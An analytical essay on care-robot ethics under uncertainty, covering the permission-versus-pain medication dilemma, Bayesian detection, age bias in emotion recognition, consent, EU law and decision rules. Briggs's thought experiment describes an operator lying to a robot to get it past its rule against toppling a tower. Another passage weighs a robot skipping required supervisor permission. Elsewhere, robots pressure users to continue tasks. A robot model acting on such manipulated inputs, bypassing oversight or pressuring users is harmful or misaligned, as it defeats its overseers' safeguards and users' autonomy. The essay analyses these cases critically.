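Scheutz and Malle describe a robot that looks after a largely immobile patient at home. It must keep his pain as low as possible, and it must get a remote supervisor's permission before giving him any medicine. One day the patient is in excruciating pain. The robot notices his expression and offers to help him find a more comfortable position, but he asks for pain medication instead. The robot knows that the medicine would be appropriate and have no medical side effects, but it tries repeatedly to reach the supervisor and fails.

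Let *P* be "the robot has permission", *H* "the patient is in pain" and *G* "the robot gives the medicine". Writing O for "it is obligatory that", the two rules are

¬*P* → O¬*G* and *H* → O*G*.

The robot ought to give the medicine because the patient is in pain, but it also ought not to, since it has no permission. It cannot fulfil both duties, although this isn't yet a logical contradiction.

Scheutz and Malle suggest that the robot might justify giving the medicine with the principle that "ought" implies "can". Under this reasoning, the robot cannot get permission, so it has no duty to get it, and it can then also drop the ban on giving medicine without permission. The last step doesn't follow, because the ban doesn't require anything impossible. The robot can obey it by leaving the medicine in the cupboard. If a lost connection cancelled the ban, the patient would lose the supervisor's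 protection whenever the wireless failed.

Facts about the patient are a better guide to what the robot should do, and the table below lists those that could decide this. Scheutz and Malle mention the pain, the safety of the medicine, the offer of a new position and the request. The other rows come from asking what else a careful nurse would want to know.

| Fact about the patient | In the original case | A change that would affect the verdict |
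|---|---|---|
| How bad the pain is | Excruciating | It is mild, so he can wait for the supervisor |
| How the medicine would affect him | No side effects | He is allergic or has already had the maximum dose, so the robot should not give it |
| Whether something else would help | He asks for medicine when the robot offers to move him | A new position relieves the pain, so he doesn't need the medicine |
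| What he wants | He asks for the medicine | He would rather bear the pain, so the robot should not give it |
| What he believes | Not stated | He thinks the tablet is a different drug, so the robot should explain first |
| What he has agreed to | Not stated, apart from the request | He and the supervisor agreed in advance on an emergency dose, so the robot may give it |
| Whether he can decide | Not stated | The illness has left him too confused to understand, so his request counts for less |

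The two formulas depend only on whether the patient is in pain and whether the robot has permission, so a mild headache creates the same duty as agony. They also leave out the patient's request. If the supervisor gave permission, the robot would have a duty to medicate a patient who was in pain but had refused the medicine.

Scheutz and Malle think a human carer's decision would depend on the severity of the pain and on the carer's empathy, willingness to ignore strict orders and ability to justify doing so afterwards. Only the severity is a fact about the patient, so two carers with the same information might act differently, and it isn't obvious which of them an engineer should copy.

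In *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures*, Scheutz asks what a robot should do when it doesn't know how much harm people face, and how much information it needs before it can decide. Gathering information can itself do harm, as in his example of a military transport vehicle carrying wounded people that detours into enemy territory to find out whether it could rescue others. The care robot has a smaller version of this problem, because the patient remains in agony while it asks him about allergies.

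Scheutz expects that the numbers needed to rank outcomes will usually be missing and impossible to obtain in time. He therefore wants robots to weigh principles and norms as people do, without exact values for everything. This avoids false precision, but the robot still needs facts. A carer who weighs relief against safety without numbers still has to know whether the patient has already taken a tablet.

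### How a person's condition changes the answer

People may also change their minds about the right action when they learn more about the person. *Toward Ethical Robotic Behavior in Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (Chen, Surendran and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 100 members of the public and 22 ethics experts about deception in two situations. In one, an older adult is learning to sort pills, and deception might keep them engaged. In the other, a child is playing the board game Connect Four, and an adult or a robot could let the child win by playing badly or allowing cheating. The researchers treated pill sorting as high-risk, because mistakes can be fatal, and the game as low-risk.

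The public answered yes or no according to their own moral views. The experts applied five ethical frameworks and could also answer "uncertain". Chen and colleagues compared the two situations at two levels of difficulty. With minor difficulty, the older adult and the child had each made one mistake. With serious difficulty, the older adult had got half the sorting wrong and the child had lost five games in a row. Each was frustrated at both levels.

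The figures below are p-values for the difference in people's answers between the two situations. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the situation did not affect the answers. Researchers usually call a difference significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

| Basis of the answers | Minor difficulty | Serious difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The public's own views | 0.0553 | Below 0.0001 |
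| Utilitarianism | 0.2188 | 0.002 |
| Kantian ethics | 0.0625 | 0.0323 |
| Social justice theory | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Ethics of care | 0.03125 | 0.001 |
| Virtue ethics | 0.125 | 0.0078 |

Wherever the difference was significant, people were less willing to accept deceiving the older adult than the child. When the difficulty was minor, the difference was significant only under the ethics of care, which puts relationships and people's needs first. When the difficulty was serious, it was significant in the public's answers and under four of the five frameworks.

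Some of these differences rest on very few people. The statistical test counts only people who answered differently for the two situations. It gives a value of 0.03125, or 2 × (1/2)⁶, if there were six such experts and all of them would deceive the child but not the older adult. With five, the value would be 0.0625, which isn't significant. Chen and colleagues also left out the "uncertain" answers, which were 22 per cent of the experts' responses on pill sorting and 38 per cent on the game.

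The result for the public is much stronger, but the design makes it hard to tell which fact caused it. The two people differ in age as well as in what they stand to lose, and people often let children win out of kindness. The tests also compare the older adult with the child rather than the same person at two levels of difficulty, so serious difficulty may have made people less willing to deceive the older adult, more willing to deceive the child, or both. Chen and colleagues suggest that the danger of sorting many pills wrongly explains the result. If so, a robot needs to know how well the person is doing and how much harm a mistake would do. It can count mistakes fairly easily, but frustration is harder to measure.

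In studies of refused treatment, the patient's wishes carry more weight. *Moral psychology of nursing robots* (Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues, 2023) reports four experiments with 2,150 participants in total. Participants read about a doctor ordering a human or robot nurse to medicate an unwilling patient by force. They preferred nurses who respected the refusal to nurses who obeyed the doctor, and judged forced medication more harshly when a robot did it. The findings held whether the patient lived or died.

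That last result doesn't show that the patient's health is irrelevant, because the death had nothing to do with the medicine. Laakasuo and colleagues cite earlier research in which people's views of a care robot's interference varied with the patient's illness, which ranged from mild vision impairment to acute schizophrenia. But someone with acute schizophrenia may also be less able to make the decision, so we can't tell from these ratings whether people were responding to the harm the patient faced or to doubts about his ability to decide.

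Safety seems to be the main exception to respecting a person's choice. *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (Zhong and Schmiedel, 2025) describes a framework for home care robots that ranks autonomy above safety, privacy and other values. When the framework's developers tested it in focus groups in several countries, older people and carers agreed with the ranking except when safety was at risk. A robot that follows this view has to judge whether a refusal is dangerous as well as record it.

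*Relational Autonomy, Dementia, and AI-Based Care Robots* argues that carers can still take into account the preferences and interests of someone who can no longer state a preference, if they think of autonomy as something that relationships help to sustain. A robot would then need information about such a person's past and from people who know her, since her present behaviour may reveal little.

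For people who can communicate, the form of consent affects what the robot must know. In *Designing Automation Boundaries for Trustworthy Smart Medication Support* (2026), 32 participants compared three kinds of automated help with medication. Twenty-nine preferred a version that let them either confirm an action or undo it, and three preferred the fully automatic version. A user who has to confirm an action gives the robot an explicit answer. But if she can only undo it, her silence may mean that she agrees or that she hasn't noticed, so the robot needs to know what she has seen.

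Collecting all this information can conflict with the values the rules are meant to protect. Zhong and Schmiedel describe a study by Kim and colleagues, who asked medical staff and caregivers about a robot that watches for falls in the bathroom. When the older person asked it to stop filming, the medical staff wanted the robot to stop immediately, while the caregivers thought it had to keep watching. In response, the researchers designed software that analyses the person's joint movements and doesn't store the camera data. That may be enough to detect a fall, but joint positions don't show whether someone is dressed, so a robot with only this information could not apply the curtain rule.

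## How a robot estimates a person's state and how it goes wrong

A care robot has to use images, sounds, what people tell it and the user's actions to work out whether the user is dressed, upset or confused.

### From an alarm to a credence

Suppose a user asks the robot to open the curtains. Before it checks its camera, the robot has a credence of 0.1, called its *prior*, that she is undressed. Its detector raises an alarm 90 per cent of the time when she is undressed, but also 40 per cent of the time when she is dressed, perhaps because it mistakes beige clothes for skin.

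Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a credence in the light of evidence, combines these figures. With U for "the user is undressed" and A for "the detector raises an alarm",

P(U given A) = P(U) × P(A given U) / [P(U) × P(A given U) + P(not U) × P(A given not U)]

= 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.36) = 0.2.

In a hundred such requests, the user is undressed for 10, and the detector raises 9 alarms. She is dressed for the other 90, and the detector raises 36 false alarms. So 9 of the 45 alarms are correct. An alarm therefore raises the robot's credence that she is undressed from 0.1 to 0.2, but she is still probably dressed. Whether the robot should then open the curtains depends on how bad each possible mistake would be.

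A manufacturer could truthfully advertise that this detector catches 90 per cent of undressed users, and a buyer might wrongly conclude that an alarm is 90 per cent likely to be correct. Overall accuracy is also misleading, because a detector that never raised an alarm would protect nobody yet be right in 90 of the 100 cases, compared with 63 for this one.

Repeated alarms can make the robot overconfident. If a second alarm were independent of the first, it would raise the robot's credence that a woman is undressed from 0.2 to 0.36. But if her beige cardigan caused the first alarm, it will probably cause the next one too, so another picture adds almost no evidence. A robot that treated alarms in ten successive frames as independent evidence would become more than 99 per cent sure that she was undressed.

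The prior should also account for the request itself, which is evidence of whether the user is dressed. Suppose she is undressed for a quarter of the time she spends in the room, and is three times as likely to ask for open curtains when she is dressed. Once she has asked, the probability that she is undressed is 0.25 / (0.25 + 3 × 0.75) = 0.1, the prior used above. If she has dementia and often forgets that she is undressed, she may be just as likely to ask either way. The prior is then 0.25, and the same alarm raises it to 0.43. The robot therefore needs some idea of what she believes about her clothing to estimate what she is wearing.

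### Estimating beliefs and goals

*Theory of mind* is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others. *Humanoid Factors* (2026) treats it as part of how a humanoid robot should infer what people think and feel, and calls for these inferences to be well calibrated as well as accurate. A robot's inferences are well calibrated if, for example, about one in five of the claims it gives a probability of 0.2 are true.

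A robot with a theory of mind has to represent a person's belief that it takes to be false. In an example from *MindPower* (2025), David leaves a mug on the kitchen table and goes out. Mia puts it in the dishwasher. When David comes back and looks around, the robot infers that he is searching for the mug and that he thinks it is still on the table, so the robot fetches it for him.

*Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (2026) describes a robot that keeps two maps of the objects in a home, one for what it takes to be true and one for what it thinks the person believes. If an object on the robot's map is too far from every object of the same kind on the person's map, the robot counts the person as mistaken about it. A language model then picks out the objects that matter for what the person is doing, and the robot tells the person about them.

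Constant correction would be tiresome, so the robot in *MindHelper* (2026) stays silent about a false belief unless it blocks the person's task. This is a sensible default when someone is wrong about where a mug is, but it would fail in the curtain example. A user's false belief that she is dressed doesn't block the task of opening her curtains, so the robot would say nothing, even though the belief makes the task harmful to her.

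Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues (2026), in *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals*, tested a robot arm that infers a partner's goal while the two build a structure from nine coloured pieces. The person and the robot each had a picture of how the structure should look from their own side, and neither could see the other's. The robot started with four candidates for the person's picture and gave each a probability of 0.25. For each candidate, a language model predicted what someone with that picture would do, then compared the prediction with what the person had done. The robot used these comparisons to update its probabilities by Bayes' rule.

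The average probability of the correct picture rose after both updates the robot made during a task. The experiment compared three versions of the robot:

| Version | Average steps | Participants who finished | Average trust score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model that infers the partner's goal | 5.2 | 5 of 5 | 84.9 |
| Same model without that inference | 6.4 | 5 of 5 | 81.1 |
| Policy trained by playing with a copy of itself | 10.2 | 1 of 5 | 57.1 |

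The participants were five graduate students aged 25 to 30, so the small advantage of the first version over the second could easily be due to chance. In simulation, two of the self-trained policies working together completed every task in an average of five steps, but when people worked with the policy, four of the five gave up in frustration. The policy had learned to work with a partner that behaved as it did, and people behave differently.

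The robot's task was also easier because the right answer was always among its four candidates. Bayes' rule cannot raise the probability of an explanation that nobody has listed. For example, a reminder robot might consider only two reasons why a man has not taken his medicine, that he forgot or that he chose not to. If the tablets make him feel sick and he is waiting for his stomach to settle, the robot may still become confident in one of the two wrong explanations. Mangalindan and colleagues list calibrated uncertainty as future work, along with having the robot seek clarification when its confidence is low.

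A robot may also "correct" a belief that is true. If Mia takes the mug out of the dishwasher again while the robot is in another room, David may be right about where it is and the robot wrong. *Who Should I Believe?* (2025) used videos of simulated interactions to study how people respond when a family healthcare robot contradicts their memory, and it warns that users may trust such a robot too much. People who already doubt their memory are especially at risk, because they may give up a correct belief when the robot contradicts it.

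### Reading feelings from faces

The curtain rule's exception for highly distressed users depends partly on software that reads faces, and such software does worse on older people.

Kim, Bryant and colleagues, in *Age Bias in Emotion Detection*, tested four commercial systems in 2019 and 2020 on the FACES database, which contains photographs of 171 adults posing six expressions. All four systems were most accurate on young adults and least accurate on people aged 69 to 80, for whom none averaged above 68 per cent. A systematic review by Gaya-Morey and colleagues found 31 studies of deep learning and older people's expressions between 2015 and September 2024, only six of which examined the effect of age.

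*Faces or Models?* (Wang, 2026) tested five openly available models on the same photographs. All five did worse on older faces, by 11.7 to 15.2 percentage points. The best model fell from 92.0 to 78.2 per cent, and the worst from 61.5 to 46.8. The work is a single-author preprint from a New York school, but it ruled out image quality, cropping and the strength of the expression as explanations for the gap.

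Human raters also did worse on older faces, with accuracy falling from 85 per cent on young faces to 76 per cent. Kim and colleagues, however, report at least 95 per cent accuracy for the human judges who validated the same database. The two sources may describe different groups of judges, and the machines look worse against the higher figure.

The models' errors depended strongly on their training data. AffectNet and RAF-DB are large collections of labelled photographs from the internet. The table gives the change in accuracy from young to older faces, in percentage points:

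| Expression | Models trained on AffectNet | Models trained on RAF-DB | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | −60.7 | −9.7 | −11.3 |
| Fear | 0.0 | −37.3 | −1.9 |
| Anger | +2.2 | −18.7 | −11.4 |
| Disgust | −1.3 | −30.5 | −13.1 |
| Sadness | −10.5 | −1.3 | −12.8 |
| Happiness | 0.0 | −0.3 | −1.1 |

The AffectNet models misread neutral older faces as sad or angry 62 per cent of the time. If a care robot used one of them and counted either label as high distress, it would open the curtains on about six in ten calm older users while they were undressed. A model trained on RAF-DB often misses fear and anger in older people, so a robot using it might refuse a user who was distressed. The manufacturer's choice of training data would therefore affect which error the robot tends to make, though the manufacturer might not have seen it as an ethical choice.

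The RAF-DB models' confidence scores were also less reliable for older people. Wang found that the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy was 0.10 to 0.20 for young faces and 0.18 to 0.33 for older ones. With a gap of 0.3, predictions made with 80 per cent confidence might be right only half the time. A robot that applied Bayes' rule correctly to such scores would still get the wrong credence. For the AffectNet models, the gap was 0.03 to 0.06 at every age.

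A small amount of retraining may reduce the problem. Wang kept each model's learned features and retrained only its final layer, which turns those features into a label, using photographs of 36 older people. The gap between young and older faces shrank to about four points or less. Both training and testing used posed studio portraits, so a care home would still need to check the result on its own residents.

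Researchers also disagree about why older faces are hard to read. In *Having Difficulties Reading the Facial Expression of Older Individuals?*, Grondhuis, Jimmy and colleagues (2021) used software to make young faces look older and showed them to 28 people. The artificial ageing lowered the odds of recognising the expression by 16.2 per cent, and real older faces lowered them further. Their title attributes the difficulty to the facial muscles rather than the wrinkles. If that is right, some of the information is missing from the face itself, and better recognition software can't recover it.

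More fundamentally, psychologists disagree about whether facial expressions reveal feelings at all. Paul Ekman held that people in all cultures recognise the same expressions for six basic emotions: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. Critics, notably Lisa Feldman Barrett, argue that people express the same emotion in different ways and make the same face for different reasons. Someone may scowl because she is angry, because she is concentrating or because the sun is in her eyes.

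The accuracy figures measure how often a model correctly identifies the expression that someone posed for the camera. They don't show how well it detects feelings, because a person can pose sadness without being sad. Suppose, with invented numbers, that distressed people look sad or angry 40 per cent of the time and other people 20 per cent of the time. Even for a robot that read every expression perfectly, seeing a user look sad or angry would only double the odds that the user was distressed.

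The critics' argument holds even if faces carry some information, as long as that evidence is too weak or too variable for how it is used. *Experimenting with Affective Computing Models in Video Interviews with Spanish-speaking Older Adults* (2025) gives them some support, because it found large differences between individuals and concluded that general-purpose emotion models fall short. A robot might do better if it learned how a particular user looks when she is upset, but it would need to observe her in that state first.

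### What people tell the robot

Cameras cannot detect some facts, such as whether a user has agreed to something, so a robot usually has to rely on what someone tells it. Briggs explored the danger of relying on such reports in a 2012 thought experiment in *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*. The robot's only rule is that it must not knock down a tower of drink cans unless the tower belongs to its operator. A program can apply this rule without error, so if the robot does wrong, its beliefs about the facts must be mistaken.

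The operator owns every tower except the red one, which he wants to destroy. When he tells the robot to knock it down, the robot refuses. He then steers the robot to face the red tower and tells it to go straight ahead. It drives through the tower because nobody has programmed it to infer that this will knock the tower down. A care robot could make the same mistake if a user asked it to press a wall switch that opened the curtains.

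The designers fix this, so the operator lies to the robot instead. He says that its sensor is faulty and that the red tower is really green. The robot accepts everything he says, so it knocks the tower down. The next version relies on its working sensors over the operator's word, so he tells it that the owner has given him the red tower. No sensor can check this claim, so the robot knocks the tower down again.

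The last version stops accepting what an operator tells it as soon as he orders something forbidden. This defeats the liar, but it also makes the robot useless to honest people who give a forbidden order by mistake. One user does this because she forgets which tower is which. Explaining the mistake doesn't help, because the robot no longer accepts anything she tells it.

The robot applies its rule correctly throughout, but even a perfect rule gives the wrong verdict if its inputs are false.

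Bayes' rule suggests that a robot should weigh a person's statement by how much likelier she is to make it if it is true than if it is false. Suppose the robot has a credence of 0.2 that the user is undressed, and she says she has just put her clothes on. If she is five times as likely to say this when it is true as when it is false, the credence falls to about 0.05. If she is so confused that she would say it just as often either way, the credence stays at 0.2. The paranoid robot acts as if every statement were as uninformative as in this second case, while the gullible robot acts as if nobody ever makes a false statement.

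Briggs wants the robot to tell a mistake from bad intent by finding out whether the operator knows the rule, realises what his order will do, and still wants it done. The robot might point out that going straight ahead will knock over the red tower, and an honest operator would apologise. But a dishonest one could lie again, and Briggs admits that it is hard to judge people's honesty from what they say. He points to research on doctors deciding whether a patient asking for painkillers is in pain or addicted. The robot caring for an immobile patient in agony has a similar problem, since too much suspicion would leave the patient to suffer.

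Honest errors are probably more common than lies in a care home. A resident with dementia may say many untrue things in good faith, and a robot that treated her first mistake as a sign of bad intent would then ignore her when she said she was in pain.

### The cost of knowing more

A robot could reduce many of these errors by collecting more data about people, but collecting it also does harm. In the curtain example, suppose the manufacturer replaces the poor detector with a high-resolution camera that raises an alarm in 95 per cent of cases when the user is undressed and 5 per cent when she is dressed. After an alarm, the credence that she is undressed is now 0.68 instead of 0.2, and the number of false alarms in a hundred requests falls from 36 to between four and five. But the camera examines her body in her own bedroom, which is itself an intrusion on the privacy it is meant to protect,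 so she might well prefer the poor detector and its needless refusals.

Engineers can reduce this loss of privacy. The two-map robot uses a language model small enough to run locally, partly for this reason. The person's information then doesn't need to go to an outside company's computers, but the robot still watches them.

The usual answer is to ask for the user's consent. Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Isn't Power*, doubt that this is enough for social robots. They argue that valid consent requires *congruence*, meaning that the user correctly understands what the robot does, and *autonomy*, meaning that she can make her own decision. Social robots put both at risk because they trigger instincts that people developed for dealing with living things.

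The robot's appearance threatens congruence. A robot can close its eyes but keep filming through a camera elsewhere on its body. Berzuk and colleagues discuss the philosopher John Danaher's view that hiding an ability in this way is a kind of betrayal, because the user lets her guard down. This would be an especially bad design for a robot that helps people dress. A visible shutter that actually blocked the camera would be better.

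The threat to autonomy comes from social pressure. In one experiment that Berzuk and colleagues describe, participants knew they could stop a dull task at any time. When they tried to stop, a robot urged them to continue, and almost half obeyed. Another robot got people to disclose intimate information by first telling them "secrets" of its own. Users may be susceptible even when they know the robot is a machine, just as people grow attached to film characters they know don't exist.

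These experiments are weaker evidence about consent than they may appear, because they tested whether people resist a robot in the moment. A person can decide whether to accept monitoring before the robot arrives, with her daughter or a nurse there to help. But her consent is valid only if she can withdraw it later, and to do that she may have to tell the robot herself, after months of friendly conversation with it. An off switch that doesn't involve talking to the robot would therefore protect her better than a longer consent form.

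Berzuk and colleagues recommend telling users as plainly as possible how a social robot misleads them, and keeping the misleading features away from anything that affects the decision to consent. They don't conclude that social robots are unacceptable, but they compare robot companies to bars, which under Canadian law owe a duty of care to customers they encourage to drink. By analogy, a company that profits from lowering people's guard shouldn't leave them to protect themselves. The comparison is most persuasive for users who have little real choice, such as someone who must either accept the robot's terms or move into a care home.

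### Emotion recognition in European law

The European Union's AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as the face or voice. The Act's rules for such a system depend largely on where it is used.

Since 2 February 2025, the Act has banned systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. A school robot may not, for example, read a pupil's face to see whether he is bored. Fora Soft's *Emotional analysis using machine learning to detect student frustration*, a software company's guide for clients, lists two of the banned uses among the most commercially attractive. In a care home, which is a workplace only for the staff, the ban seems to stop a robot from inferring a nurse's emotions but not a resident's.

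The Act classes any emotion recognition it allows as high-risk. The provider must manage the risks, use suitable training data and make human oversight possible. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including emotion recognition, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as machinery and medical devices. A separate duty to tell people when an emotion recognition system is analysing them has applied since 2 August 2026.

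The Act's definition covers only some of the ways a care robot can infer what it needs to know about a user. The recitals exclude physical states such as pain and fatigue, so the definition covers software that infers distress from a user's face but not software that infers pain, even though both may respond to the same grimace. It also excludes a robot that infers distress only from a user's words, because text is not biometric data, although that robot may infer just as much about how the user feels.

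## Reaching a verdict from probabilities

A user asks the care robot to open the curtains. Its detector raises an alarm, and after allowing for false alarms, the robot has a credence of 0.2 that she is undressed. It must still either open the curtains or refuse, and three simple ways of deciding from that credence do not all give the same verdict.

### Three methods applied to one request

The robot could act on the *most likely state*, treating the most probable description of the user as if it were true. Opening the curtains for a dressed user is worth +2 and refusing her is worth −2. The user is probably dressed, so the robot opens them.

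It could instead compare expected values, using the invented numbers from the start:

Opening: 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × (−20) = −2.4

Refusing: 0.8 × (−2) + 0.2 × 0 = −1.6

Both results are negative, but refusing is less bad, so the robot refuses.

Or it could calculate the probability that each action is permissible, which HERA's designers call the *belief in permissibility*. HERA's utilitarian principle permits only the best available action, which is opening if the user is dressed and refusing if she is not. The belief in permissibility is therefore 0.8 for opening and 0.2 for refusing. Whether 0.8 is enough to permit opening depends on a threshold that someone has to choose.

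| Method | Opening | Refusing | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest state | +2 | −2 | Opens |
| Expected value | −2.4 | −1.6 | Refuses |
| Belief in permissibility (utilitarian) | 0.8 | 0.2 | Opens if the threshold is 0.8 or lower |

A robot that sets "dressed" to true whenever that is more probable than not, and then runs the logical curtain rule, is acting on the most likely state. This method ignores the stakes, so it would give the same verdict if exposure were worth −2,000. Its verdict also depends on how an engineer divides up the possibilities. Suppose the robot has a credence of 0.4 that the user is fully dressed, 0.3 that she is in her underwear and 0.3 that she is naked. The most likely state is "fully dressed", so the robot opens the curtains. If the engineer merges the other two states into "undressed", that becomes the most likely state at 0.6, and the robot refuses,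 even though the user and the evidence are the same.

Expected value accounts for the stakes, and its verdict is easier to follow when cases are counted. If the robot opens the curtains after each of the 45 alarms in a hundred requests, it pleases 36 dressed users and exposes 9 undressed ones, which totals 72 − 180 = −108. If it refuses every time, it annoys the 36 and exposes nobody, which gives the higher total of −72.

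The verdict changes at the credence *p* for which the two expected values are equal:

2(1 − *p*) − 20*p* = −2(1 − *p*)

4(1 − *p*) = 20*p*

*p* = 1/6, or about 0.17.

The robot opens the curtains if the probability of exposure is below 1/6 and refuses if it is above. The second line shows how this threshold is calculated. A needless refusal is 4 points worse than granting the request, and an exposure is 20 points worse than refusing, so one exposure counts as much as five needless refusals. In general, if these differences are *c* and *h* points respectively, the threshold is *c*/(*c* + *h*). This supplies the threshold that the published curtain rule lacks, but only for someone who accepts the values.

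People will disagree about those values, but the disagreement may matter less than it seems. With this detector, the robot can have only two credences, 0.2 after an alarm and 1/55 (about 0.02) if the detector stays silent. Any switching point between the two makes the robot refuse after an alarm and open the curtains otherwise. When *c* is 4, every exposure value between −16 and −216 gives such a switching point. Two carers who put exposure at −20 and −200 would therefore want the robot to behave the same way, though a detector with finer readings could make their disagreement matter.

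If the robot opens the curtains only when its belief in the permissibility of opening them is at least 5/6, it behaves exactly as it would with expected values. But this threshold is right only for the values in this table. A robot that applied one fixed threshold to curtains, medicines and tea would treat mistakes about all three as equally serious.

### Cake or death

Lindner and colleagues introduced belief in permissibility so that a robot could learn what people value, instead of relying on an engineer to write in every utility. They replace HERA's single causal agency model with a pair (*B*, *π*), which they call a doxastic causal agency model, from the Greek word for belief. *B* is a set of causal agency models, each a complete description of the situation, and *π* gives each model a probability. The belief in permissibility of an action *a* under an ethical principle *p* is

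belPerm(*a*, *p*) = the sum of *π*(*m*) over every model *m* in *B* in which *p* permits *a*.

The example is "cake or death", a puzzle from the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong. A robot can either kill three people or bake them a cake, and it doesn't know whether deaths are good or bad, or whether cakes are. That gives four models, which start out equally probable.

| | M₁ | M₂ | M₃ | M₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
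| Value of a cake | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Value of three deaths | −3 | −3 | +3 | +3 |
| Probability at the start | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| After someone praises a cake | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| After someone then condemns a death | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.16 |

The robot updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. It assumes that it will observe praise for a thing with probability 0.8 if the thing is good and 0.2 if it is not, and it makes the matching assumption about condemnation. It calculates the last row by multiplying the probabilities of M₁ and M₂, in which deaths are bad, by 0.8, and those of M₃ and M₄ by 0.2. The results are 0.08, 0.32, 0.02 and 0.08, which add up to 0.5, so the robot doubles each of them so that they add up to 1.

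HERA can then work out the belief in permissibility of each action under its three principles:

| Principle | Action | Start | After the praise | After the condemnation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Bake | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| | Kill | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Double effect | Bake | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| | Kill | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Pareto | Bake | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| | Kill | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.36 |

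The praise for the cake has no effect under the utilitarian principle. Three deaths count for more than a cake in every model, so the best action depends only on whether deaths are good, and the praise is no evidence about that. Lindner and colleagues predict that human utilitarians would also find the praise uninformative, and say this could be tested.

After the praise, a utilitarian who compared expected values would already prefer baking, because its expected value rises from 0 to 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 while that of killing stays at 0. The belief in permissibility, however, is still tied at 0.5. Both calculations use the same utilities and evidence, but belief in permissibility depends only on which action is best in each model, not on how much better it is.

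The Pareto figures for the two actions add up to more than 1 because the principle often permits both. In M₁, where cakes and deaths are both bad, neither action dominates the other, so the principle permits killing three people to avoid baking a bad cake. M₁ contributes 0.16 of the final 0.36.

The example covers uncertainty about what people value, and it assumes that their praise is a fair guide to what is good. If a family applauded the robot for mocking a confused relative, the robot would learn that mockery is good. Lindner and colleagues left uncertainty about causes and intentions to later work. Their example therefore doesn't cover doubt about whether a user is dressed, which is partly doubt about what opening the curtains will cause.

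Their definition is general enough to include it, however. An engineer could put two models in *B*, one in which opening the curtains exposes the user (probability 0.2) and one in which it does not (probability 0.8). This produces the figure of 0.8 in the three-way comparison. Under double effect, opening also has a belief in permissibility of 0.8, because the harm outweighs the good if she is undressed. Under the Pareto principle the figure is 1. Only opening grants the request, so refusing never dominates it, and the principle would permit opening the curtains even if the robot were certain that she was undressed.

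### Jackson's drug case

Lindner and colleagues define belief in permissibility as a measure of how sure the robot is that an action is permissible, but they give no rule for acting on it. A case in the philosopher Frank Jackson's *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection* (1991) shows that the obvious rule, taking the action with the highest value, can lead to very bad choices.

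In a case Feldman retells, Dr Jill has three drugs for her patient John. One will relieve his illness without fully curing it. Of the other two, X and Y, one will cure him completely and the other will kill him, and she has no way of telling which. Let the partial cure be worth 8, the complete cure 10 and death −100.

| | If X is the cure | If Y is the cure | Expected value | Belief in permissibility (utilitarian) | Belief in permissibility (double effect) |
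|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe drug | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| Drug X | 10 | −100 | −45 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Drug Y | −100 | 10 | −45 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The safe drug has by far the highest expected value, and almost any doctor would choose it. Under the utilitarian principle, however, the belief that it is permissible is 0, because it is the best drug in neither state. A robot that took the action with the highest belief in permissibility would choose X or Y, with an even chance of killing the patient, in order to gain two points. Adjusting the threshold doesn't help, since any threshold that permits the safe drug also permits the other two. Acting on the most likely state is no better, because the robot would give the patient X even if the probability that X is the cure were only 0.51.

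Double effect permits the safe drug in both states because it tests each action without comparing it with the alternatives. It avoids the problem more by luck than by solving it, since a fourth drug that only relieved a slight itch would also get a belief in permissibility of 1.

In the fact-relative sense, Dr Jill knows that giving the safe drug is wrong, because one of the others would be better. In the evidence-relative sense it is clearly right. The belief in permissibility of an action is the probability that it is right in the fact-relative sense, and the drug case shows that an action can be right given the evidence even when this probability is zero. The two calculations make the reason plain:

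Expected value of *a* = the sum of *π*(*m*) × (the value of *a* in *m*)

Belief in permissibility of *a* = the sum of *π*(*m*) × (1 if the principle permits *a* in *m*, otherwise 0)

When a rule reduces an action's value to a 1 or a 0, the result no longer shows how far the action fell short of the best one. The safe drug falls short by 2 points and the wrong risky drug by 110, but both score 0. An engineer therefore can't take a rule that works well when the facts are known, run it on every possible state of the user, and combine the verdicts by probability. The engineer has to combine the values by probability first, and then apply the rule to the totals.

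The curtain example becomes a drug case if the robot has a cautious third option. Suppose it can open the curtains by a few centimetres, which is worth +1 if the user is dressed and −1 if she is not. Opening fully is better if she is dressed, and refusing is better if she is not, so the robot's degree of belief that the partial opening is permissible under the utilitarian principle is 0. Yet the partial opening has an expected value of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, compared with −2.4 for opening fully and −1.6 for refusing. A robot that considered only which action was most probably right would never choose this compromise, which a tactful carer might think of immediately.

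What is right given the evidence may also differ from what is right given the robot's own credence, because the robot may misread the evidence. Holly Smith's *The "Prospective View" of Obligation* examines Michael Zimmerman's theory, which ties what an agent ought to do to the degrees of belief that her available evidence warrants. A robot that treats repeated alarms as independent evidence may be almost certain that the user is undressed, when its evidence warrants a credence much nearer to 0.2. On Zimmerman's view, what the robot ought to do depends on the warranted credence, so it would act wrongly if it refused a very important request because it was almost certain.

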